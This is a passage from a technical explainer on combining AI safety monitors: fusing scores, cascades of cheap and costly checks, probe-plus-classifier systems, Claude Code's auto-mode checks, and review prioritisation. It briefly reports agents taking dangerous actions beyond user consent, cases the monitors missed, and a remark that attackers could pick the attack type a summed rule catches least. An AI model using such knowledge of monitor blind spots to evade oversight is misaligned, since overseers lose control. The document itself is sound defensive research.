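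Overlapping errors are a bigger problem. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, stress that the Chair–Varshney rule is optimal only when the verdicts are conditionally independent and their rates are known. In the invented test results for A and B, both monitors flagged 55% of harmful cases and 0.3% of harmless ones. The true likelihood ratio when both flag a case is therefore 0.55/0.003, or about 183, but multiplying their separate ratios gives 80 × 60 = 4,800.

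This error changes the list's order. If C's errors are independent of A's and B's, the likelihood ratio is about 96 when only A and B flag a case and about 357 when only A and C do. C is the weakest monitor, but once A has flagged a case, C's flag is more informative than B's because it doesn't repeat A's false alarms.

An operator that kept the old order would first review cases flagged by all three monitors, then those flagged by A and B. These two groups use the whole 0.3% false-alarm budget and catch 55% of harmful cases. Reviewing cases flagged by A and C second, then filling the rest of the budget with those flagged by A and B, catches 64% at the same false-alarm rate.

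The remedy is to count how often each whole combination of verdicts occurs among known harmful and harmless cases, and to sort by those shares. Three monitors require estimating eight shares in each group, but ten require 1,024, far more than a few hundred harmful examples can support. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends the Chair–Varshney formula with terms for the correlations between verdicts. The extended rule describes the problem exactly, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data required because it needs the correlations among pairs, triples and all larger sets of verdicts.

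### Adding scores instead of verdicts

Turning a score into a verdict discards information. A case just above monitor A's threshold counts the same as one far above it, and a case just below counts as not flagged. When the operator fills the last part of the budget with a fifth of the cases that only A flags, choosing those with A's highest scores should work better than choosing at random.

Fixed verdicts can even make a second monitor useless at a particular budget. Suppose two identical, independent monitors each have a false-alarm rate of f and a catch rate of c, and the operator wants to keep the combined false-alarm rate at f. The best rule flags every case that both monitors flag and a random half of those that only one flags. Its false-alarm rate is f² + ½ × 2f(1 − f) = f, and by the same calculation its catch rate is c, so the two monitors together perform no better than one. Thomopoulos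 and colleagues prove that with identical sensors and fixed verdicts, at least three are needed to catch more than one sensor does at the same false-alarm rate.

They also calculated how much information the verdicts lose. Each of their four simulated sensors has a 95% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. In the second row, each sensor sends one more bit to show the operator whether its reading was far from the threshold.

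| What each sensor reports | Combined catch rate | Combined false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 99.95% | 1.4% |
| Verdict and one bit of confidence | 99.98% | 0.13% |
| Full reading | 99.98% | 0.1% |

That single bit recovers nearly all of the loss. A language-model monitor that answers only yes or no could similarly output whether its confidence is high or low, provided that its confidence separates correct flags from incorrect ones.

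With full scores, the lemma still applies, and x now stands for the scores. Take the two equally good monitors from the comparison of OR-rules and AND-rules, whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 for harmless cases and 2 for harmful ones. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ = 2. For one monitor with a score of x:

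ln Λ(x) = d′x − d′²/2

If the scores are independent within each group, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add. The only part of the total that varies between cases is d′(x₁ + x₂), so ranking cases by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of their scores.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the sum catches 53% of harmful cases, compared with 43% for the AND-rule and 23% for one monitor. The sum does better than the AND-rule because a very high score from one monitor can make up for a middling score from the other.

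The gain shrinks if the scores are correlated. Adding two scores doubles the distance between the averages. If the scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, the sum has a variance of 2 + 2ρ. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives:

d′ of the sum = d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

| Correlation within each group | d′ of the sum | Catch rate at 0.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 53% |
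| 0.25 | 2.53 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 2.14 | 27% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 23% |

A correlation of 0.5 removes about two-thirds of the gain in catch rate. For n equally good monitors, the fraction under the square root becomes n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the same formula for effective number that Kohli applied to language-model judges. As n grows, d′ approaches 2/√ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 2.83, so an unlimited number of such monitors with their scores added up would catch 53% of harmful cases, the same as two independent monitors.

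### When only one monitor can see the attack

A sum works badly for specialized monitors. If only one of the two monitors can detect an attack, the other adds only noise. The sum then has a d′ of 2/√2, or 1.41. At the same false-alarm rate, it catches 9% of attacks, while an OR-rule catches 17%.

The lemma explains the difference, because a different kind of attack has a different likelihood ratio. If half of the attacks are visible only to the first monitor and half only to the second, the ratio for a pair of scores is the average of the two monitors' ratios:

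Λ(x₁, x₂) = ½ exp(2x₁ − 2) + ½ exp(2x₂ − 2)

Exponentials grow so quickly that the larger score almost completely determines the result. For example, scores of 3 and 0 have the same sum as two scores of 1.5, but the likelihood ratio is about 27 for the first pair and 2.7 for the second. Ranking cases by this ratio is nearly the same as ranking them by their higher score, and raising an alarm when the higher score passes a threshold is an OR-rule.

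Neyman and Pearson described this difficulty using a diagram in which possible observations lie around one point if the hypothesis is true and around either of two others if it is false. The best region for detecting one alternative is not the best for detecting the other. Only some problems have a single rule that works best against every alternative, and monitoring for several kinds of attack is usually not one of them.

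If the operator knows the mix of attacks, they can average the likelihood ratios, weighting each by how common that kind of attack is. With normal scores like these, the simple sum catches more than the OR-rule as long as fewer than about three-quarters of attacks are visible to only one monitor. But an attacker who can choose the kind of attack would pick the kind the sum catches only 9% of the time.

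A compromise is to raise an alarm if the sum is high or if either score is extreme. Suppose the operator allows a false-alarm rate of 0.2% for the sum and 0.05% for each monitor's own score. The combined rate is just under 0.3%, because some false alarms overlap.

| Rule | Both monitors see the attack | Only one sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 53% | 9% |
| Either score is high (OR) | 31% | 17% |
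| Sum is high or either score is extreme | 49% | 13% |

Compared with the sum alone, the compromise catches four percentage points fewer of the attacks visible to both monitors and four points more of those visible to only one. The gain matters more than the loss because the sum alone misses more than nine in ten of the attacks visible to only one monitor.

### Learning the weights from examples

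Real scores are not neatly normal, and monitors differ in quality. Operators can learn the weights from labelled cases instead of deriving them. The usual method is logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of harm is a weighted sum of the scores:

ln(P(harmful) / P(harmless)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A computer then finds the weights that make the known labels most probable. The operator can train on every harmful example and only a sample of the harmless ones. Under the model, this changes the constant b but not the weights, so the ranking stays the same.

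Ranking cases by their estimated probability of harm produces the same order as ranking them by the likelihood ratio, because the odds of harm are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the base-rate odds, which are the same for every case. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that ranking by this probability, which they call the risk score, gives the highest possible ROC curve at every point. This result holds for the true probability, and a fitted model can do worse if its assumptions are wrong or its data are poor.

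*Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (Meisner, Carone and colleagues, 2017) explains when a weighted sum is the right form. If scores are normally distributed, with the same spread and correlations among harmful and harmless cases, the best weighted sum beats every non-linear combination. In general, no single set of weights is best at every false-alarm rate. Logistic regression fits all of the data at once, and most of that data lies far from the threshold an operator will use.

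Their own method searches for the weights and threshold that catch as many positive cases as possible in the training data without exceeding a chosen false positive rate. In simulations with two medical markers and 200 to 800 training examples, it did better than logistic regression in various scenarios. However, those simulations allowed false positive rates of 5% to 20%, and at least 16% of the simulated people had the condition. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, 800 harmless examples would contain only two or three false alarms, so an operator would need a much larger set to use the method.

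Learned weights are also prone to *overfitting*, meaning they reflect accidents of the training examples. Meisner and colleagues expect the risk to grow with the number of markers relative to the sample size. Safety teams have few harmful examples. A model trained on 30 harmful cases and 100,000 harmless ones has plenty of data on false alarms but little on attacks. If five of the 30 come from the same incident and monitor C happened to catch it, C's weight may be far too high.

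Testing the weights on the examples used to fit them gives results that are too optimistic, as Huang, Qin and Fang point out in *Optimal Combinations of Diagnostic Tests Based on AUC*. They recommend cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the weights on part of the data and tests them on the rest. To estimate performance on unfamiliar attacks, an operator should hold out a whole family of attacks at a time, as Kisielewicz and colleagues did.

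Overlapping errors can also produce a negative weight. If a strong monitor has a d′ of 2 and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with those of a weaker monitor, the best weight for the weaker one is negative whenever its d′ is below 1. A high score from the weaker monitor then mainly reflects an error that both share, so subtracting it cancels some of the noise. This makes sense for attacks like those in the training data, but if a new attack triggers only the weaker monitor, its flag will make the case look safer. Restricting all weights to zero or more prevents this but slightly lowers average performance.

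### The case for equal weights

With few harmful examples, the operator may do better not to fit weights. According to *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013), the counting rule, which gives every sensor's verdict the same weight, is widely used because it requires no knowledge of the system.

Dawes (1979) makes the same argument for scores in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. One of his examples uses test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's previous university to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students. Weights fitted on half of the students and tested on the others gave predictions that correlated at 0.38 with the ratings. Putting the three measures on a common scale and weighting them equally gave 0.48. The admissions committee's judgments correlated at only 0.19,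 although that figure covers just 23 of the students.

Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and a moderately wrong weight may be worse than an equal one. Dawes reports that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal weights on new data. Five monitors would therefore need 75 to 100 observations, and an operator should probably count only the harmful cases. These figures are only a rough guide, because Dawes looked at correlations across the whole range of outcomes, while monitoring depends on the very top of the scale.

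Equal weights only work if a higher score always points towards harm and all the monitors use a common scale. Without a common scale, a monitor that scores from 1 to 10 would outweigh one that scores from 0 to 1.

The monitors should also be of similar quality. The next table assumes that the scores are independent and normal, the first monitor has a d′ of 2, and the false-alarm rate is 0.3%. The best weights are then proportional to each monitor's d′.

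| d′ of the second monitor | First monitor alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 53% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 39% | 40% |
| 1 | 23% | 27% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 16% | 25% |

Weighting two monitors equally loses almost nothing when the second monitor's d′ is three-quarters of the first's. If it is less than about 41% of the first's, adding the second monitor with equal weight is worse than leaving it out. A team with few harmful examples could drop clearly weak monitors and weight the rest equally, which only requires knowing roughly how good each one is.

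### A probe and a classifier together

Cunningham and colleagues tested weighted sums on three real monitors, all trained to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were separate classifiers: a small model trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of that size.

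The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack the system tried to get such help. The classifiers were not trained on any exchanges from these people. The team set every monitor and every combination to refuse 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat, so that all were compared at the same false-alarm rate.

To combine two monitors, the team took a weighted average of their *logits*, the numbers that σ turns into scores between 0 and 1:

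combined logit = α × logit₁ + (1 − α) × logit₂

A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so averaging logits is close to adding up log likelihood ratios. Averaging the final scores would give different results at the top of the scale, where monitors with low false-alarm rates have their thresholds. For example, scores of 0.9999 and 0.5 have a lower average (0.75) than two scores of 0.8, but their average logit is higher (4.6 compared with 1.4). If the scores are calibrated on balanced data and independent, the first pair is much stronger evidence of harm.

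The probe combined with the small classifier let through the fewest attacks. This combination clearly beat either monitor alone. It also beat the pair of classifiers, even though a probe takes almost no compute to run, unlike a second classifier. Combining the two classifiers brought only a modest improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues explain this by the overlap in the monitors' judgments. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two monitors order the same exchanges, was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two classifiers. That fits the formula for summed scores, in which a lower correlation means a larger gain. But they measured the correlation only on attack attempts, and overlap on harmless conversations also affects how low the threshold can go. The probe alone also nearly matched the small classifier and beat the even smaller one, so some of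 the advantage may come from its accuracy rather than its different errors.

The team chose α for each pair on the same exchanges it used to measure the result, so the reported gains are somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small, because each pair has only one weight to adjust and the test set is large. Equal weights were also close to the best for the probe and the small classifier, so that result doesn't depend on careful tuning. The cascade that Anthropic tested on live traffic gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

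*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* also found that combinations of different monitors detected more misbehaviour than several copies of one monitor did. Both results come from monitors that all targeted the same kind of misbehaviour, the case where adding scores should work best.

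## Cascades: cheap checks first, costly checks later

To add two monitors' scores, an operator has to run both on every case. A probe is inexpensive enough for that, but a capable language model may not be. A cascade runs the more expensive monitor only on the cases where its result is most likely to change the outcome.

### One threshold or two

In a plain cascade, each stage either clears a case or passes it on, and only cases that every stage flags become alarms. This is an AND-rule run in series. If monitor C runs first, monitor A checks only the 5,005 cases a day that C flags, and the alarms are the same as if both monitors had checked every case.

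A two-threshold cascade lets the first monitor raise some alarms by itself. Kramár and colleagues define it for a probe followed by a language model:

score at or below the lower threshold: clear the case

score between the thresholds: let the language model decide

score at or above the upper threshold: flag the case

The operator could send the costlier check every case whose probe score falls within a band of equal width on either side of the probe's normal threshold. Choosing the band's upper and lower thresholds separately is at least as good on the data used to choose them, because the equal-width band is one of the options.

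When people review the alarms and harmful cases are rare, the upper threshold often saves very little. If 0.1% of harmless cases scored above it, they would cause 100 false alarms a day, a third of the 300 daily reviews. Sending those 100 cases to the second monitor would add only 0.1% of the cost of running it on everything, and would probably remove most of the false alarms. An upper threshold makes more sense if the second monitor is slow and the case is urgent, or if the operator doesn't trust the second monitor to clear the most suspicious cases.

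### What a cascade costs

For two stages, the average cost is:

average cost per case = c₁ + s × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second monitors on one case, and s is the share of cases that the first monitor passes on. Suppose C costs 1 unit per case, A costs 100, and C passes on 5% of cases. Running C first costs an average of 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per case, compared with 101 for running both monitors on every case. Running A first costs about 100 units, roughly 17 times as much as running C first, even though a plain cascade raises the same alarms in either order.

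Published figures fit the formula. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two classifiers in which the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed roughly 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of the second classifier alone. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, matching the share they report. Passing on fewer cases would have saved little, so the team needed a first stage that used less compute.

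The second stage costs more in total than the first when c₂ is greater than c₁/s, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of one check at each stage and s is the fraction of requests the first stage passes on. Kisielewicz and colleagues apply this rule to web traffic. If the first stage passes on 5% of requests, the second stage costs more in total once one of its checks costs more than 20 first-stage checks. The threshold rises to 100 first-stage checks at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

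The cost of human review exceeds all of these figures. Jev, the commercial model in that study, costs about $26 per million requests, or $2.60 for 100,000. At $30 an hour, a six-minute review costs $3, more than running Jev on the whole day's traffic. An operator whose last stage is human review can therefore afford much more computation in earlier stages if it removes even a few false alarms.

The formula uses average costs, so it can mislead if the cases that reach the second stage are unusually long. Language models are priced by the token, so checking an agent session that lasts an afternoon may cost hundreds of times as much as checking a single question.

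### Mistakes that later stages cannot correct

If the first stage clears a harmful case, no later stage examines it. For a two-threshold cascade, the catch rate is:

catch rate = h + m × d

Here h is the share of harmful cases above the upper threshold, m is the share between the thresholds, and d is the share of those middle cases that the second monitor flags. If h is 30%, m is 50% and d is 80%, the cascade catches 70% of harmful cases. A perfect second monitor would raise that only to 80%, because the first stage has already cleared the other 20%. A plain cascade has no upper threshold, so h is zero.

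Monitor C catches only 50% of harmful cases, so it makes a poor first stage at its current threshold. The operator should lower the threshold until C clears very few harmful cases, even if it then passes on many more harmless ones. Another option is to give the first stage an easier task. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system at OpenAI whose first stage checks only whether the content concerns biology, while a later stage decides whether it is dangerous.

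The next table shows how much the first stage lowers the catch rate. It uses the two equally good, independent monitors from the earlier comparisons, again with a combined false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The last two columns give the cascade's catch rate when the final decision uses only the second monitor's score and when it uses the sum of both scores.

| Harmless cases passed on | Harmful cases passed on | Catch rate, second score only | Catch rate, sum of scores |
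|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 23% | 53% |
| 10% | 76% | 42% | 51% |
| 5% | 64% | 43% | 48% |
| 1% | 37% | 35% | 35% |

Running the second monitor only on the tenth of traffic that the first monitor passes on, and adding the two scores, catches nearly as much as running both monitors on everything. Most cases that the first monitor clears score so low that the second would rarely have lifted the sum above the threshold. If the first monitor passes on only 1% of traffic, even a perfect second monitor could not raise the catch rate above 37%, because the first has already cleared the rest of the harmful cases.

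### Ten stages that search for faces

In *Robust Real-time Object Detection*, Viola and Jones (2001) used a long cascade to find faces in photographs. The problem resembles monitoring because faces are rare. A typical image has about 50,000 positions and sizes to check and at most a few dozen faces, according to their paper *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*.

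In a plain cascade of K stages, the rates multiply:

catch rate = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

Their example is a face detector with ten stages. Each stage catches 99% of faces but wrongly flags 30% of everything else, so it would be nearly useless alone. Together, the ten stages catch 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of faces and wrongly flag 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000, of non-faces.

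The cascade is also fast. If each stage sends 30% of the harmless cases it sees to the next stage, the average harmless case goes through 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … stages, or about 1.4. Viola and Jones compared a ten-stage cascade with a single detector that used the same total number of image features. The cascade was about as accurate and nearly ten times faster. Their later detector had 38 stages and ran fewer than two of them on average.

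The multiplication works only if each stage's rate is measured on the cases that reach that stage. Cases that reach later stages are harder than average because earlier stages have removed the easy ones. Viola and Jones addressed this by training each stage on false alarms from the earlier ones, but an operator who combines ready-made monitors lacks this protection. In the invented test results for A and B, B flags 1% of all harmless cases but 30% of the harmless cases that A flags, so if B came second, its false-alarm rate would be 30 times the rate measured on ordinary traffic.

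Every stage also needs a very high catch rate. If each stage caught 95% of faces instead of 99%, ten stages would catch only 60% of them, and at 90% per stage they would catch 35%. Viola and Jones therefore describe the first stage as a "pre-filter", which may pass on half of the non-faces but must miss almost no faces. Ordinary training aims for the fewest errors overall, so they changed their training method to penalise misses more heavily. Showing that an AI monitor misses less than 1% of attacks is difficult because, by the rule of three, it takes about 300 harmful test cases without a miss.

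### Two checks in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode uses a plain cascade with two language-model stages. The first answers only yes or no. The second runs only on actions the first has flagged, and it writes out its reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested them on the two sets mentioned earlier, 10,000 tool calls and 52 dangerous actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

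| | False alarms on real tool calls | Missed real dangerous actions | Missed synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the second stage. Of 10,000 harmless tool calls, 850 reach it and 40 remain flagged, so it clears about 95% of the harmless calls it receives. Of 100 dangerous actions, 93.4 reach it and 83 remain flagged, so it wrongly clears about 11% of the dangerous actions it receives. For the synthetic leaks, it wrongly clears only about 4%.

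That 11% is five or six of the 52 real actions, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 24%. The direction of the effect is certain because the second stage of a plain cascade can only remove flags.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

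The two stages get the same text apart from the final instruction, so the service can reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing. Most of the extra computation comes from the reasoning that the second stage writes. Some actions skip both stages. For example, edits to files inside the user's project go unchecked because the user can review them later through version control. Accepting early mistakes there is sensible, since most are reversible.

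When a flag blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. The system stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, so the company can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If the example service sent such flags to reviewers, its 100,000 harmless cases a day would produce 400 false alarms, more than the team could read.

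### A probe that watches every exchange

Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the first classifier in their cascade with a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The system refuses if a weighted sum of the two scores is high enough. The weights are nearly equal, as the experiments on combining probes and classifiers had suggested. The probe's score therefore still counts after the probe has passed a case on, as in the last column of the table on passed-on cases.

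The team ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which records what a system would have done without letting it act. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. In the example service, that would be 5,500 cases a day for the classifier and 50 final flags. The classifier therefore cleared about 99% of the cases it received.

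The probe uses almost no computation, so the formula puts the cascade's average at 0.055 times the classifier's. The earlier pair of classifiers used 0.43 times as much computation as the classifier, about eight times the cascade's average, which matches the ratio the team reports. The new system needs about 40 times less computation than the team's original classifier, which read every exchange. A newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline had already reduced computation about threefold, so the cascade accounts for only part of that saving.

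The team paid people to attack the system, because a low flag rate doesn't show that it catches attacks. They made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The pair of classifiers had five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 1.7, so finding one is not clear evidence of improvement. The results support the claim that the probe let the cascade run on much less compute without an obvious loss of protection.

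The new cascade also flagged more real traffic than the old one (0.05% versus 0.036%). Both rates are far below the 0.38% Anthropic published for its first system of this kind.

### Letting the probe decide the clear cases

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds to monitor for cyberattack requests. They accepted the selected probe's verdict when its score was above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and sent the cases in between, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either monitor alone. Flash had an error of 2.04% when it checked every case, and the probe had 2.64%. These errors are weighted averages of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most, and the same measure was used to set the thresholds.

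A cascade can be more accurate than either of its monitors alone because the two make different mistakes. Sending more than the best share of cases to the language model, Flash, raised the error again, so the probe was apparently more accurate than Flash on cases where it was very confident. One setting also outperformed Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

These gains are uncertain. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking. They also drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, though they consider this harmless because they varied only one quantity. The error is also weighted, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed attacks. The safer conclusion is that the cascade did about as well as the language model at a small fraction of the cost.

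As a second stage, Flash gave a lower error than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the comparison excluded the cost of Pro's reasoning. An operator should test a mid-sized model before paying for the most capable one.

### First stages that have not seen the attack before

All of these savings depend on the first stage passing on the attacks that matter. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested this for web requests, using a first stage that can close a request as harmless, raise an alert or pass it on. The table shows the share of path traversal attacks that different first stages passed on when they could also pass on 5% of harmless traffic. The researchers either included this family of attacks in training or held it out. In the last column, each first stage sent Jev the 20% of traffic it ranked highest, and Jev chose what to pass on within the same overall 5% limit.

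| First stage | Family in training | Family held out | Held out, with Jev as a middle stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.8% | 55.4% | 79% |
| Model of short character sequences | 97.3% | 2.1% | 19% |
| OWASP Core Rule Set | does not learn | 86% | 97% |

Jev forwarded 99% of the attacks when it checked every request, but only 19% when the character-sequence model screened requests first, because most of the attacks never reached Jev. An accurate second monitor cannot make up for a first stage that ranks an unfamiliar attack below ordinary traffic.

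As a first stage, the fixed rules lost far fewer attacks than either trained detector did. With the rules in front, the cascade passed on at least 89% of the attacks in every held-out family, while Jev ran on only a fifth of harmless traffic. The researchers didn't fit the rules to any attacks, so removing a family from training didn't affect the rules. This doesn't show that rules are better in general, because these attack families were already public and a new attack may match none of the rules. The same caution applies to Jev.

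A tighter limit makes the problem worse. When the first stage could pass on only 0.1% of harmless traffic, ModernBERT passed on 6% of the held-out traversal attacks, while Jev still passed on 82% to 97% of the attacks in each family. An operator who can send only 0.3% of traffic to human review should therefore apply that limit just before human review, not at the first stage. The first stage can pass on several per cent of traffic to another automatic check.

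### From 422,509 events to 85 alerts

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured what each stage of a security pipeline loses, using logs from a simulator modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulator recorded every layer of the network and identified each person and device correctly, so Canale treats the good results as best cases.

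| Stage | Items a day |
|---|---|
| Events in the logs | 422,509 |
| Signals from automatic detectors | 4,732 |
| Alerts, after the pipeline groups related signals | 85 |

A language model then reviewed the 85 alerts, about 0.02% of the original number of events. This review still made up nearly all of the computing cost. The detectors cost about $0.0001 a day to run, while each call to the model cost between $0.0008 and $0.009.

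The simulated period contained 73 attacks, and the stages before the language model raised alerts for 39 of them. Canale tried two Gemini models as the last automatic stage. They reduced false alarms from about 33 a day to about three, but one model closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks and the other did so for 17. Analysts would have seen alerts for only 27 or 22 of the 73 attacks. Most of the missed attacks were the 34 for which the earlier stages raised no alert.

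An upper threshold is useful for sending the most suspicious alerts straight to analysts, as one redesigned pipeline did. The language model could close the remaining alerts only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 127 attacks that had reached that stage, though only 25 of those attacks depended on its verdict.

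The redesigned pipeline had better detectors and a better way of grouping their signals, as well as different thresholds. In one simulated period, the same Gemini model kept 37% of attacks when it ran after the old early stages and 67% when it ran after the new ones. The perfect record did not hold on three fresh periods, where the model filtered out four of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on it. The pipeline also detected only 17% of attacks in those periods that were of types Canale had kept out of its tuning.

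### Fewer readings per mammogram

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested triage on real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women, randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

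According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That makes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, a 45% reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual reduction of 44%.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (catch rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
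| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that compares the trial's successive reports. The researchers followed the women for two years, so the sensitivity accounts for cancers that radiologists had missed and corresponds to an end-to-end catch rate, which few studies of AI monitors can measure. The difference in later cancers could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, raises sensitivity without helping anyone.

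Triage explains the saved work, but the higher sensitivity more likely came from the AI system marking suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. Dropping a second reading cannot by itself reveal more cancers.

The AI system also did not clear anyone by itself. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that at least one radiologist still has to read each examination. The first stage could reduce the attention a case received, but a person could still correct its mistakes. An AI operator can't do this for all of its traffic, because reviewers can read only 0.3% of it. It could do this for alarms, giving most of them one reviewer and the highest-scoring tenth two.

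A separate trial let software clear examinations without a human reading. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the trial compared the two methods on the same 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But according to cancer.fr, recalls for more tests rose by 14.8%, and the results did not show that this increase stayed within the trial's limit.

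This is closer to an AI cascade, where most cases get no human review. The software again both sorted the examinations and supported the radiologists' decisions, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of clearing low-risk examinations. Cancer was also at least 60 times as common among these women as harmful cases are in the example service, and the trial did not test the first check against people trying to evade it.

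## Deciding which alarms are reviewed first

A fixed threshold holds every alarm to the same standard, but the workload varies. A cascade that sends reviewers an average of 300 alarms a day may send 240 one day and 400 the next. A team that can read 300 a day has 60 reviews to spare on the first day and leaves 100 alarms unread on the second.

An alternative to a fixed threshold is *top-k review*, in which reviewers read the k highest-ranked cases each day, whatever their scores. If k is 300, reviewers have the same workload every day, but the lowest score they review changes from day to day. When only 240 cases score above the usual threshold, they also read 60 that score below it, and when 400 score above it, they skip 100 of those.

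A fixed threshold suits harms so serious that someone must look at every case above a certain risk. The operator then needs reserve staff for days when many cases exceed the threshold. Top-k review suits a fixed-size team and harms that can wait, since nobody knows which cases are the day's top 300 until the day is over. An operator can also use a threshold for the most serious alarms and top-k review for the rest.

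Top-k review needs only scores that put cases in the right order, whereas a rule such as "review everything with at least a 5% chance of harm" needs calibrated scores. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, shows the difference. A standard correction lowered every model's calibration error without changing any verdicts. Human review helped more when a model's confidence was a good indicator of which of its verdicts were wrong.

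A threshold can also move with the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that answers questions and can pass doubtful ones to human experts. They proved that the best rule passes a question on if:

expected cost of a wrong answer > cost of a review + cost of the extra delay to other cases

An extra case causes more delay when the queue is long, so the standard for review rises on busy days, as it does in top-k review. Unlike in top-k review, the operator can apply the standard without waiting until the end of the day. The proof assumes that experts are always right and that the operator knows the cost of each error, review and delay.

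### Harm averted per minute

A long review uses time that reviewers could have spent on other cases. The ranking should therefore divide the harm that a review is expected to avert by the time it takes:

priority = probability of harm × severity / review time

Suppose reviewers read a case with a priority of 0.2 and skip one with a priority of 0.5. Each minute they move to the skipped case averts another 0.3 units of harm. If they review cases from highest priority to lowest, no such improvement remains. The result can be slightly worse than the best possible selection because reviewers can't read part of a case, but the loss is at most the value of one case a day.

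| Alarm | Chance of harm | Severity | Expected harm | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible leak of customer data | 2% | 100 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Possible spam campaign | 20% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The leak has twice the expected harm of the spam campaign but takes three times as long to review. In an hour, a reviewer could prevent 20 units of harm on average by reading ten alarms like the leak, or 30 units by reading 30 alarms like the spam campaign.

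Severity should include only the harm a review can still prevent. If half the spam has already gone out, that alarm's priority falls to 0.25 and reviewers check the leak first.

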